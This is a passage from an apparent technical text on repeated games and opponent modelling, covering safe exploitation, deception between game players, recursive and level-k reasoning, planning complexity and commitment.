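Fixed thresholds would eventually ruin the method. A fair coin gives a share of heads more than 10 points from one half in about 3.5% of 100-round epochs, so an algorithm that kept testing in this way would restart again and again. It would also never notice an opponent who chose heads 55% of the time. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore lower the thresholds over time and lengthen the epochs even faster. In an epoch of N rounds, the probability that the share of heads is off by more than ε is at most

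1 / (4Nε²).

If each epoch is eight times as long as the last and has half the threshold, this bound halves with each epoch. The chances of error then shrink fast enough that the algorithm may never raise another false alarm.

AWESOME has two guarantees, both with probability 1. If all the other players eventually become stationary, it converges to a best response to them. If all the players use AWESOME, they converge to an equilibrium, though it may differ from the one they computed. Earlier methods achieved both only in games with two players and two actions each, and only if each player could see the other's action probabilities. AWESOME requires observing only the other players' actions.

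The algorithm needs to know the game, which must be the same in every round, and to be able to compute an equilibrium. No method known at the time could do that quickly in every case. All copies of the algorithm must also compute the same equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm left open how quickly the algorithm converges.

Neither guarantee covers an opponent who keeps changing and uses some other method. A hider who alternates heads and tails passes the equilibrium test in every epoch, so the guesser keeps randomising and earns 0, although she could win every round. A more dangerous hider could exploit the long epochs, which last 100, 800, 6,400 and 51,200 rounds under the schedule above. Suppose he imitates the 70% coin for the first three epochs, and she happens to pick heads after the first. She earns about 2,880 over the next two. If he then hides tails throughout the fourth, she loses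 51,200 before she tests him again.

Some later tests don't need epochs. Suppose the guesser starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.4 after each head and by 0.6 after each tail. If heads and tails are equally likely, the score's expected value stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so she can check it after every round without increasing that risk. With the 70% coin, it usually reaches 20 within a few dozen rounds. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses such tests to watch for departures from equilibrium. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), players use statistical tests to decide when to punish someone for abandoning an agreed policy. They randomise and see only each other's actions, so they may punish an innocent player or miss a guilty one. The paper shows that sufficiently patient players can still sustain a wide range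 of cooperative outcomes as approximate equilibria.

### One method for both casinos

The gambler with two slot machines has a similar problem if she doesn't know whether the casino is honest. UCB is suitable only if it is, but Exp3 is needlessly slow when the casino is honest.

In *The best of both worlds*, Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) showed that a single algorithm can come close to the best possible regret in each case. Their algorithm, SAO, starts by treating the payments as random and checks whether they continue to look random. If they don't, it switches permanently to a version of Exp3.

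Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, removed the need for a test. Like Exp3, their method keeps an estimate L of each machine's total loss, but in round t it plays each machine with probability

4 / (η²(L − x)²), with η = 2/√t,

where x is the number below every L that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In an honest casino where one machine pays 0.1 more than the other, their total losses differ by about 0.1t after t rounds. The chance of playing the worse machine is then roughly 1/(1 + 0.1√t)², or 0.8% by round 10,000. Ignoring random variation, her regret over a million rounds comes to about 70, compared with about 830 for Exp3. In a rigged casino it still grows only like √n. Later work, including *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021), covers cases in between, such as random payments that an adversary sometimes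 corrupts.

The gambler can't use these methods to find out whether the casino is rigged. They are also designed for low ordinary regret, the measure that failed in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) notes that such learners are still widely used despite this weakness.

In a zero-sum game this matters less, because low regret limits what an opponent can take. In matching pennies, at least one of the guesser's two fixed strategies, always calling heads or always calling tails, would have earned 0 or more, whatever the hider did. A guesser with low regret therefore can't fall far below 0. If she uses Exp3, she can expect to lose no more than about 3,300 over a million rounds, after doubling its upper limit on regret because winnings range from −1 to 1. An opponent who knows her method may be able to take much of what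 the limit allows. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) gives explicit strategies that make a large family of such learners incur about as much regret as theory permits, ignoring constant factors.

Outside zero-sum games, an opponent can gain a fixed amount per round while the learner shows little regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a leader who plays one action for the first half of a game and another for the second, against a learner who always chooses the action with the best total payoff so far. During the first half, one of the learner's actions builds up a large loss. That action becomes the learner's best reply when the leader switches, but the earlier loss keeps the learner from choosing it for most of the remaining rounds. The leader earns more than it could with any fixed policy announced in advance.

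A learner can guard against this by using a stricter measure, swap regret. For each action, it measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing that action with another every time it was used. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) reports earlier proofs that low swap regret is necessary to stop an opponent from gaining by manipulation. It may not be sufficient when there are several learners. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), two learners each want to match a third player's choice, while the third player wants the learners to disagree. If the third player alternates between choices, both learners keep randomising almost evenly and independently, so they disagree about half the time even though each has low swap regret.

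### Exploiting a pattern without relying on it

A player who suspects a pattern can trust it partly, rather than completely or not at all. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors seems to play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The table shows three policies.

| Policy | Average if the pattern is real | Average against an opponent who knows the policy |
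|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Rock a third of the time, paper two thirds | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle policy earns two thirds of the possible gain for a third of the risk. The break-even calculation for each pair of neighbouring policies gives thresholds of 1/9 and 1/3 for the chance that the opponent knows the player's policy. The player should always choose paper if that chance is below 1/9, use the middle policy if it is between 1/9 and 1/3, and play all three moves equally often if it is higher.

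Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, did this for poker, where there are too many policies to list. Their restricted Nash response is the best policy against an opponent who follows the suspected pattern with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) adds that when the opponent is not following the pattern, it knows about the player's beliefs. The restricted Nash response is an equilibrium policy when p is 0 and a best response to the pattern when p is 1.

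The definition also limits how much a player risks against a perfect opponent. She could always get at least the game's value by playing her equilibrium policy, so a restricted response must do at least as well on average across the two cases. Her exploitability, which is the most a perfect opponent could take beyond the game's value, is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times her gain against the pattern. At p = 0.5, it can't exceed the gain. In tests on Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker, *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) found that a related method's exploitability with p = 0.5 rarely reached a tenth of the gain. The exceptions came against opponents who already played almost perfectly, so there was little to gain.

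In two-player Texas Hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that these policies were much harder to exploit than best responses but still profited from the suspected tendency. But the policies need a good model of the opponent. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that the method requires many observations and can fit accidental features of the data. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling addressed this by letting the player rely more on the model where she has more data.

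Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, added a check on the policy itself. Their program counts the opponent's actions and keeps only departures from equilibrium that pass a statistical test. It builds a cautious model from these and computes a restricted response. Before playing that response, the program calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the response if that amount is above a chosen limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't raise its expected loss above the limit.

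They tried this against 24 artificial opponents in Leduc hold'em, with 800 hands per match and a limit of 0.15 chips a hand.

| Method | Average gain late in the match, chips per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Probe, and exploit only after winning money from it | 0.034 | Not reported |
| Best response to the model in half the hands | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with a limit | 0.209 | 0.150 |
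| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |

Playing a best response in half the hands gains slightly more than the limited response, but risks losses over thirteen times as large. Rock-paper-scissors shows why. Someone who plays paper in a third of the rounds and randomises evenly in the rest risks 0.33 a round, as the middle policy does, but gains only 0.08 instead of 0.17.

The limited response earned less than a fifth of what perfect knowledge would have, largely because small habits are hard to confirm. Li and Huang estimate that detecting a rise from 10% to 28% in how often an opponent does something takes about 1,000 observations of that kind of situation, and a match of 800 hands provides only tens of them. The method that probed first did even worse, losing money to three opponents because it kept paying for probes that never settled the question.

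This was possible because Leduc hold'em is small enough for a computer to calculate the worst case exactly. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) considered larger games where players have only an approximate equilibrium. They proposed measuring safety against the worst result of that approximate policy, which gives a weaker but usable guarantee. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends mixing a model with a worst case to games with more players and games that are not zero-sum.

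### When the pattern is bait

The hider can also imitate a coin on purpose. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) compares such a player to a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. The paper studies opponents who judge a player only by how often she has used each action. It defines the deception bonus as the extra amount she can earn against such an opponent by choosing her sequence of actions carefully instead of announcing a fixed policy and following it.

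The bonus can be arbitrarily large, or it can be zero, for example when the opponent has an action that is best whatever the deceiver does. In random games against an opponent who always played the best reply to past frequencies, the average bonus was much larger when the game was zero-sum. It grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. A deceiver doesn't need to know exactly how the opponent learns. If she has a list of possible learning rules, she can try the best deception for each and learn from the results which works best. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this method achieves at least half of the best possible total payoff, minus an amount that becomes small relative to that total in a long game. But finding the best sequence of actions can be computationally very hard, so deceivers may have to settle for less.

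More observation doesn't solve the problem. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) studies a player who tries out a strategy in practice games and then decides whether to use it in the next game. She wants its chance of winning that game to be above some target. One possible opponent never changes. Another plays the same way as the first for n games and then fixes the weakness she was exploiting. The records of the first n games look the same for both, so no test on them can distinguish the two opponents.

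If the player stops practising as soon as the evidence reaches a set level, an opponent who sees the same evidence knows when she will stop and can change just beforehand. Lyu and Xu proved that any rule based only on the visible results has this weakness. They solve it by making the stopping time depend on a secret random number. To limit the chance of a wrong choice to 5% no matter when the opponent changes, the player can have at most a 5% chance of choosing the strategy after any particular game. She therefore needs at least 19 possible stopping times to have a 95% chance of choosing it at all.

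This makes testing much slower. Suppose a strategy starts with a 65% chance of winning and the target is 60%. Apart from constant factors, a 5% error rate requires about 1,920 games if the opponent might change, but about 290 if the test only has to be valid against opponents who don't. A 1% error rate requires about 9,600 and 440. The weakness also has to last that long. In replays based on 21 people's recorded matches against a rock-paper-scissors program, Lyu and Xu's method, given 80 further rounds, found a strategy that still won at least 55% of the time in 8.8% of cases. With 200 rounds, this fell to 1.6%, because the longer tests gave the program more time to learn.

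The secret stopping time works only if the opponent can't tell when practice has ended. Lyu and Xu assume this, but a sudden rise in the stakes would reveal it. Suppose the hider imitates the 70% coin for 50 rounds while the guesser calls heads, and loses about 20. If the next round is worth 100 instead of 1, the hider chooses tails and comes out about 80 ahead. He gains on average whenever the large stake is more than 0.4 times the number of rounds he has to wait, but he needs to know that the large stake will come. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) cites a related result that uncertainty about how long a relationship will last can reduce the manipulator's advantage in repeated contracts.

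The guesser can limit her losses even if she can't identify the hider. If she is willing to lose 10 overall, she starts with a budget of 10, adds her expected winnings after each round given what the hider did, and never risks more than the budget contains. After the 50 rounds, it holds about 30. In the round worth 100, she can call heads with 65% probability, because her expected loss if he hides tails is then 100 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 30. If he does hide tails, she ends up 10 down overall on average, where always calling heads would have left her 80 down. If the hider is a coin, she earns 12 on average in that round instead of 40. Li and Huang tested a similar method in poker, against an opponent who first showed an obvious weakness and then played a perfect reply. Their program lost 0.009 chips a hand with the limit and 1.25 without it.

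A guesser who won't risk anything can't start exploiting the hider. While she guesses at random, her expected winnings are 0 whatever he does, so a budget that starts at 0 stays there. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed that a player can exploit an opponent while still guaranteeing at least the game's value overall, but only in games where the opponent can make certain outright mistakes, which they call gifts. If the hider left the coin uncovered in one round, for example, the guesser would be certain to win that round and could risk those winnings later. Ordinary matching pennies has no gifts, so she must risk some loss to find out whether the pattern is real.

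## How much modelling of others limited computation allows

A hider who imitates a coin relies on what he thinks the guesser will conclude from his moves. She can protect herself better if she anticipates this, but he may have anticipated that too. Each further step of this reasoning takes time and memory, so a player with a deadline must eventually stop.

### Models inside models

*A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 1995) sets out a procedure for reasoning about other agents, called the Recursive Modeling Method. An agent starts with a table of what it would gain from each combination of its own action and everyone else's. To predict the others, it builds a similar table for each of them, and it may suppose that they do the same for it.

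Every chain of tables ends, because the agent runs out of knowledge about what others know. It then uses a no-information model, which treats all of another agent's possible actions as equally likely. A chain can also end in a sub-intentional model, which predicts behaviour without assuming beliefs or goals. For example, if the supposed agent might be a piece of furniture, this model predicts that it will stay where it is.

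In Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's example, two robots survey a dangerous site. A view from the low hill is worth 2 and one from the high hill is worth 4. Both robots benefit from whatever either one sees, but each robot's travel is subtracted only from its own result. Going to the low hill subtracts 1 for robot A and 2 for robot B, while going to the high hill subtracts 2 for A and 1 for B. The table gives A's results.

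| A's action | B goes to the low hill | B goes to the high hill | B stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the low hill | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Go to the high hill | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay put | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Trees stand between B and the high hill, and A puts the chance that B can see it at 10%. A doesn't know how B models A, so it assumes that B considers all of A's actions equally likely. If B can't see the high hill, it earns an average of 0 by going to the low hill and 1 by staying put, so it stays. If B can see the high hill, it goes there, because that earns it an average of 3.67, more than any other action. A therefore expects B to stay with probability 0.9 and go to the high hill with probability 0.1. Going to the low hill is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 to A, staying put is worth 0.4, and going to the high hill is worth 2, so A goes to the high hill.

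*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extended nested modelling to a series of decisions in a world that no agent fully observes. Its interactive POMDP adds models of other agents to the hidden state that a planner has beliefs about. A level-0 planner has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as random noise. A level-1 planner also has beliefs about level-0 models of the others, and so on. Every finite chain of models therefore ends with an agent treated as a fixed or reactive process.

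One example is a game with two doors. Behind one is a prize worth 10, and behind the other is a tiger. If the player opens the tiger's door, she loses 100. She can open a door or lose 1 to listen for a growl, which she hears on the correct side 85% of the time. With one turn left, she should open a door only if she is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. After one growl she is 85% sure, and after two from the same side she is 97% sure.

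Now suppose a second player opens each door with probability 0.1 every turn. Opening a door moves the tiger to a random door. If the first player treats this as noise, two matching growls make her 95% sure, and she opens the other door. But she may also hear a door creak, and creaks are 90% accurate. If she allows for what the second player is doing, silence during the second growl makes her 97% sure and a creak makes her just under 90% sure. After a creak she should listen again, because the tiger has probably moved.

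Using this extra information can take a lot of computation. Suppose an agent deals with four others and considers three possible models of each. That makes 12 models at depth one. The agent in each of these models also deals with four others and considers three models of each, so there are 144 models at depth two and 1,728 at depth three. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that, in general, with at most M models at each level, a planner who reasons to depth l has to solve about M^l ordinary planning problems.

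The growth is much slower when everyone can see the whole state of the world. For two agents in this position, *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) gives a method whose cost grows in proportion to

k × h × |S|²,

where k is the number of levels, h is the number of steps ahead and |S| is the number of states. With 100 states and 10 steps, each further level adds about 100,000 operations, so eight levels cost only twice as much as four. Each level needs just one table of best actions, which the next level can look up. When part of the world is hidden, the other agent's action depends on what he has observed, and the planner has to keep track of many possible beliefs he might hold.

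### Planning alone, in a team and against a team

Hidden information makes planning difficult because it greatly increases the number of policies. Suppose a guard sees one of two signals each round and chooses one of two actions. If she remembers nothing, she has four policies. If she can use everything she has seen over ten rounds, there are 2,046 possible signal histories and 2^2,046 policies, a number with 616 digits.

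A method might find the best policy without trying every policy. Computer scientists ask whether any method can do this in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The table gives results for several kinds of planning. A "complete" problem is at least as hard as every other problem in its class.

| Problem | Complexity | Is there a fast general method? |
|---|---|---|
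| One planner who can't see everything | PSPACE-complete | None known |
| A team whose members see different things | NEXP-complete | Proved impossible |
| A team like this against another team | NEXP^NP-complete | Proved impossible |
| A team whose members remember nothing | NP-complete | None known |
| An equilibrium in an endless game, with policies that depend only on the current state | PPAD-complete | None known |

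*Competition adds complexity*, by Goldsmith and Mundhenk, proves the results for competing teams and for teams without memory, and cites earlier proofs for the other two kinds of planning. All four results apply to games that last no more steps than the size of their description. If the game never ends, the problem for one planner is undecidable, so no program can solve every case.

The names in the table describe how hard it is to find or check a plan. For a problem in NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is slow. A problem in PSPACE needs only a moderate amount of memory, though it may take a very long time. In NEXP, checking a proposed plan can take exponentially long, and for a team the plan may be too long to write down. In NEXP^NP, the plan must also work against every policy the other team might use.

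Planning for a team is harder than planning for one person. One person can summarise everything she has seen as a single set of beliefs about the world, but a team member also has to allow for what her partner may have seen. Goldsmith and Mundhenk's proof, which builds on earlier work, represents this difficulty as a game in which two partners claim to know how to tile an enormous square floor so that neighbouring tiles match. An examiner asks each partner separately which tile goes in one position. The two positions are sometimes the same and sometimes adjacent, and neither partner knows which position the other was asked about. To be sure of passing, they need to share a correct plan for the whole floor. Forty yes-or-no signals are enough to name any position on a floor with over a million tiles along each side, so a short game can require an enormous plan. When there are two teams, the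 first team's floor must also end with a row of tiles that the second team can't use to start a correct floor of its own.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that the team result rules out a fast general method, and that the proof relies on no unproved assumption. The result also means that nobody can quickly convert every team problem into a single-planner problem of moderate size, unless several complexity classes that researchers distinguish turn out to be the same.

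Finding an equilibrium is difficult in a different way, because one certainly exists but searching for it may take a very long time. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) proves that the endless game in the table stays PPAD-hard even if only one player can act in each state. It also gives restrictions on the rewards that make these turn-based games solvable in polynomial time.

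These are all worst-case results. They show that any general method will be slow on some large problems, but not that a given problem is one of them. They also don't rule out a good approximate answer for a particular game. Some two-player zero-sum games are an exception. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) describes fast exact methods for those that end after a limited number of steps, if both players see the true state or if the possible sequences of play form a tree.

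Knowing the opponent's policy doesn't always let a player find the best response to it. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* cites a proof that finding the best response to an arbitrary strategy can be impossible for any computer program. The opponent has limited computation too, so a player shouldn't assume that the opponent has found his best policy just because one exists.

### Level-k and cognitive hierarchies

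Economists who study how people play games often use a simpler nested model, called a level-k model. A level-0 player doesn't reason about others. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on. Each player has one model of everyone else, so the number of models grows by one with each level instead of multiplying.

The usual example is a game where many people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is 50. Level-1 players therefore choose 33.3, level-2 players choose 22.2 and level-3 players choose 14.8. In the only equilibrium, everybody chooses 0. When Rosemarie Nagel ran this game in an experiment published in 1995, many choices were near 33 and 22, and few were near 0.

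A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, which is unlikely. In 2004 Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a cognitive hierarchy instead. Each player believes that the others are spread over all the lower levels, in the right proportions relative to each other. The share of people at level k is

e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average level. They found that an average of about 1.5 fitted many games. With that average, 22% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2.

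A level-2 player then thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and chooses 26.7. A level-3 player chooses 23.9 and a level-4 player 22.8. The average of everyone's choices is about 33.5, so the winning number is about 22.3. Going from level 1 to level 2 moves a player's choice by 6.7, while the next two levels move it by only 2.8 and 1.1. Someone who works out the equilibrium and chooses 0 does worse than a level-1 player.

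Reasoning further than the opponent can also backfire in matching pennies. Suppose a level-0 hider always hides heads. A level-1 guesser calls heads and wins. A level-2 hider expects that call and hides tails, so a level-3 guesser calls tails. If she does this against the level-0 hider, she loses every round. She needs to reason one step further than he does, so she has to find out how far he reasons. Engineers have applied the same idea to a chase between two vehicles in an unpredictable wind, where each vehicle estimates the other's level during the chase.

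### What a further level is worth

Vidal and Durfee (1995), in *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality*, measured the value of further levels in a simulated hunt. Four predators on a grid tried to surround a prey that moved at random, or to pin it against a wall. Each predator chose its moves by building tables of payoffs, as in the robot example. With one level, a predator treated the other three as moving at random. With two levels, it also built a table for each of them, for a total of four. Three levels required 13 tables, and four levels required 40. The results are averages over at least 20 runs. The last column is calculated with Vidal and Durfee's formula for total time, assuming that building a table takes 3% as long as a move.

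| Method | Tables per move | Turns to trap the prey | Total time, counting the tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 1 | Never trapped it | Never trapped it |
| Two levels | 4 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Three levels | 13 | 22.4 | 31.1 |
| Four levels | 40 | 17.3 | 38.1 |
| Selective modelling | 4.2 | 18.5 | 20.8 |
| Move towards the prey | None | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Predators that treated their partners as random did worse than those that ignored their partners and simply approached the prey. The second level of modelling produced most of the improvement. The third level saved only one turn and the fourth saved another five, so the gains didn't shrink steadily. If tables take 3% of a move to build, two full levels are better than three or four.

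The selective method started with one table and added another only if the estimated benefit outweighed the extra computing time. It did nearly as well as four full levels with about a tenth of the tables. The estimates relied on stored results from three or four levels that Vidal and Durfee had already run on many random positions. The times in the table don't include this preparation.

In *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, Vidal and Durfee asked when a seller should model others and when it should accept the market price. They simulated five buyers and eight sellers in 10,000 auctions, and repeated this 100 times for each mix of agents. Each seller's goods had a fixed quality, which could differ between sellers. A level-0 seller learned from experience which prices earned it the most. A level-1 seller chose its price using records of the prices that buyers had accepted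 and other sellers had offered.

When every seller supplied the same quality, prices settled and the level-1 seller had no advantage over similar level-0 sellers. When qualities differed, prices kept changing and the level-1 seller won more often. For similar groups of agents, its share of sales rose linearly with the proportion of auctions in which the price changed. Vidal and Durfee explain that both types of seller have time to learn the right price in a stable market, but only the level-1 seller learns quickly enough in a changing one.

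The level-1 seller lost its advantage when the buyers began keeping records of each seller's quality. It assumed they couldn't tell good sellers from bad ones, so it charged too much and earned less than a level-0 seller with the same goods. The advantage also shrank as more sellers started modelling others. Once more than four did, a level-0 seller earned more than a level-1 seller with the same quality.

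Researchers have also used simulations to test how many levels of reasoning about others are useful. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) pitted agents that reason at different depths against each other in four competitive games. A first-order agent considers what another agent believes and wants, and a second-order agent also considers what others believe about its beliefs. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), the same researchers studied agents that trade. First-order reasoning helped the agents offer better trades, and second-order reasoning helped further because they could allow for competing offers. The gains became smaller beyond the second order, as in more abstract settings. Agents that have to work out a way of communicating sometimes cooperate better with fewer levels.

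A further level is useful only if the others reason at the level below it, and few people reason many levels deep. This fits the small changes in the number game after level 2. But none of these studies shows that two levels are always enough. The fourth level saved the predators more turns than the third, and a seller facing well-informed buyers would have needed a second level just to catch up with them.

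### Leaving out models that don't matter

An agent might be tempted to stop modelling when a more detailed model predicts a worse result. Vidal and Durfee warn against this, because ignoring what others will do doesn't stop them from doing it. Their selective method instead asks whether the new model would change the agent's choice. The gain is

(payoff of the new choice) − (payoff of the old choice) − (cost of the extra thinking),

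with both payoffs calculated from the improved forecast. If the choice stays the same, the agent has only lost time.

By this test, robot A didn't need to model robot B. If A had treated all of B's actions as equally likely, the high hill would have been worth 2.67, the low hill 2.33 and staying put 2, so A would have gone to the high hill anyway. Modelling B more deeply doesn't change A's choice. If B can see the high hill but expects A to go there, B would rather stay put or go to the low hill, and the high hill remains best for A. But if there were no trees, A's first model of B would predict that B goes to the high hill. The low hill would then be worth 5 to A instead of 2, so the model would gain A up to 3, less whatever A loses by taking time to think.

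Another way to save work is to merge models that predict the same behaviour. B might stay put because it can't see the high hill, because it has no fuel or because its motor is broken. A can treat these as one model when it chooses a hill. An agent dealing with four others, with three models of each at every level, has 1,728 models at depth three. If it can reduce the three models to two at every level, it has 512.

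In 2007 David Pynadath and Stacy Marsella took this further in work on minimal mental models. Their first method merges models that predict the same behaviour in the situations the modeller faces. The second also merges models that predict different behaviour if the difference doesn't affect how well the modeller does. In the robot example, A can merge "B stays put" with "B goes to the low hill", because the high hill is A's best choice in both cases. A third method allows merges that make the modeller do slightly worse, up to a limit the modeller sets.

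An agent can safely merge its models of another agent only while its own options and the other's behaviour stay as expected. Suppose A has ignored whether B is going to the low hill or staying put. If the road to the high hill closes, that difference matters, because A should go to the low hill if B is staying and stay put otherwise. Two models can also give the same predictions for a while and then diverge, as happens with a coin and a hider who imitates one. A guesser can merge these models to predict the next round, but not to plan for a later round with higher stakes.

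### Treating a crowd as fixed

Suppose 10,000 drivers choose between a bridge and a tunnel each morning. The bridge takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 400 cars, and the tunnel takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 400 cars. If 6,000 drivers use the bridge, both routes take 25 minutes and nobody gains by switching. A driver doesn't need to model the other 9,999, because her switching to the bridge would add only 0.15 seconds to its travel time.

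She can save effort by modelling a random sample. A sample of about 100 drivers is enough to estimate the share who use the bridge to within 10 percentage points, 95% of the time, whether there are 10,000 drivers or a million. In 2020, Adam Eck and colleagues used a similar approach for simulated firefighting robots that could drop out when they ran out of supplies. Each robot modelled a few of its neighbours and used them to predict the rest. The researchers proved limits on how much a robot could lose by doing this.

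Sampling works well if the people left out resemble those in the sample and have about as much influence. It is risky when one person has far more influence than the others. If one of the 1,000 traders in a market is a wholesaler who supplies the rest, a random sample of 100 traders will miss the wholesaler 90% of the time.

The driver doesn't need to model any individual if the crowd is large enough. In a mean-field model, each member responds to the crowd's average behaviour and ignores her own effect on it. In equilibrium, these responses produce the average everyone expected, as they do when 6,000 drivers choose the bridge. Gabriel Weintraub, Lanier Benkard and Benjamin Van Roy applied a related idea to competing firms in 2008. In their oblivious equilibrium, a firm considers only its own condition and the long-run average state of its industry. They showed that oblivious equilibrium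 approximates a full equilibrium in large markets, provided no small group of firms dominates. The price-taking seller also ignores its own effect on the market when it treats the price as given.

The average also has to be predictable. If each driver independently chooses the bridge with probability 0.6, the number on the bridge typically varies by about 49, which changes the journey time by only seven seconds. But if a radio station warns of ice on the bridge, thousands of drivers may switch together, and the average of past mornings then predicts traffic poorly, however many drivers there are.

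One driver may be able to treat the crowd as fixed, but someone with more influence may not. Suppose 2,000 drivers follow the same navigation app, and it redirects them all from the tunnel to the bridge. The bridge now takes 30 minutes and the tunnel 20. The app's designer has to account for this effect, though a driver choosing separately would not. A city planning a toll also has to predict how the crowd will respond, for the reason Lucas gave about government policy.

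### A model has to fit inside its modeller

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, describes a limit that would remain even if computers were much faster. Someone playing a video game can in principle keep a complete model of the game in his head, but someone acting in the real world is part of that world and smaller than it, so she can't hold a complete model of it. Such a model would have to include a fully detailed model of herself, which alone would take up as much room as she does.

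The same problem arises when two people each try to hold a complete model of the other. Reflective oracles, as *Embedded Agency* notes, help only agents with unlimited processing power. A short description is sometimes enough, as it is for the counting machine in matching pennies, but an agent with a complete description of something may not have time to work out what it will do. The survey allows that an agent might know the exact laws and starting conditions of its world but be able to calculate their consequences only roughly.

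So the true explanation of another person's behaviour will often be missing from the models a player considers. Still, if she starts with ten rough models, gives each the same weight and updates by Bayes' rule, her predictions will be nearly as good as those of the best one. Measured by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, as in the triangle experiment, her total score will be at most ln 10, or about 2.3, worse than the best model's, however long the game lasts. But all ten models may be poor, and *Embedded Agency* warns that if the true model isn't among them, her beliefs may swing back and forth forever. Accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices either, especially if the other player's behaviour depends on what she does.

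People cope with limited computation by modelling tables and chairs instead of atoms. Describing the Go program by its goal is also a rough model, but predicting its moves still requires working out which ones would help it win. A record of past behaviour takes more memory but less computation. A customer can predict a shopkeeper's January sale from his earlier sales, without considering what he wants, until a rival opens across the road. *Embedded Agency* includes among its unsolved problems how an agent should decide when to switch from a rough model to a more detailed one.

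## Objects placed by agents and agents that act like objects

A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her truck needs only a very rough model of it. The boulder will follow the slope whatever she intends, so she should treat it as a fixed process and swerve. But somebody may have pushed it because drivers on that road always swerve. In that case, the boulder is there because of how drivers like her behave, even though its path still doesn't depend on her.

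Suppose hitting a boulder costs the driver 100, and swerving costs her 10 because part of her load falls down the slope. Boulders fall by chance on 1 trip in 100. Thieves who live below the road can sell what she drops for 8. Rolling a boulder takes effort worth 4 to them, and a crash leaves them nothing to sell because it destroys the load. While drivers swerve, the thieves roll a boulder on another 20 trips in 100. The table gives the driver's average cost per trip.

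| Driver's policy | Thieves stop when rolling doesn't pay | Thieves roll whatever she does |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Never swerve | 1.00 | 21.00 |
| Swerve just under half the time | 0.55 | 11.55 |
| Swerve only for boulders that fell by chance | 0.10 | 20.10 |

If the thieves respond to her policy, never swerving is better than always swerving, even though she then hits every natural boulder. Swerving just under half the time is better still, because the thieves then expect slightly less than ½ × 8 = 4 from each boulder, which doesn't cover their effort. If she can recognise natural boulders, her best policy is to swerve only for those. But if the thieves will roll boulders whatever she does, she should always swerve.

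Once a boulder is rolling, swerving saves her 90 whether or not thieves rolled it. To deter the thieves, she must be willing to give up that 90 by not swerving if they roll one anyway, and they must know that she is. If they can't tell one truck from another, they will respond to what drivers usually do, so a single driver who refuses to swerve will suffer the full loss from a crash while barely changing the thieves' plans.

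### Giving up the ability to respond

*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, studies how people gain by limiting their own choices. In one example, two people, each with a map and a radio, parachute into unfamiliar hills and have to find each other. If one radio can send but not receive, its owner can announce where he is and say that he will wait there. His partner can't argue with him, so she has to do all the walking and can treat him as a landmark. He would gain just as much by pretending that his receiver was broken.

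Schelling called a move like this a commitment. A bargainer can commit himself by sending a delegate who has no authority to change the offer, and an army can do so by burning the bridge behind it. The thieves' boulder works the same way. Once it is moving, the thieves can't stop it, so the driver gains nothing by shouting at them.

A commitment is useful only if the other side learns about it in time to respond. The walker could switch off her radio before her partner speaks, or announce first that she can't receive messages. If both walkers do this, they may end up waiting on separate hills.

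### Imitating a machine

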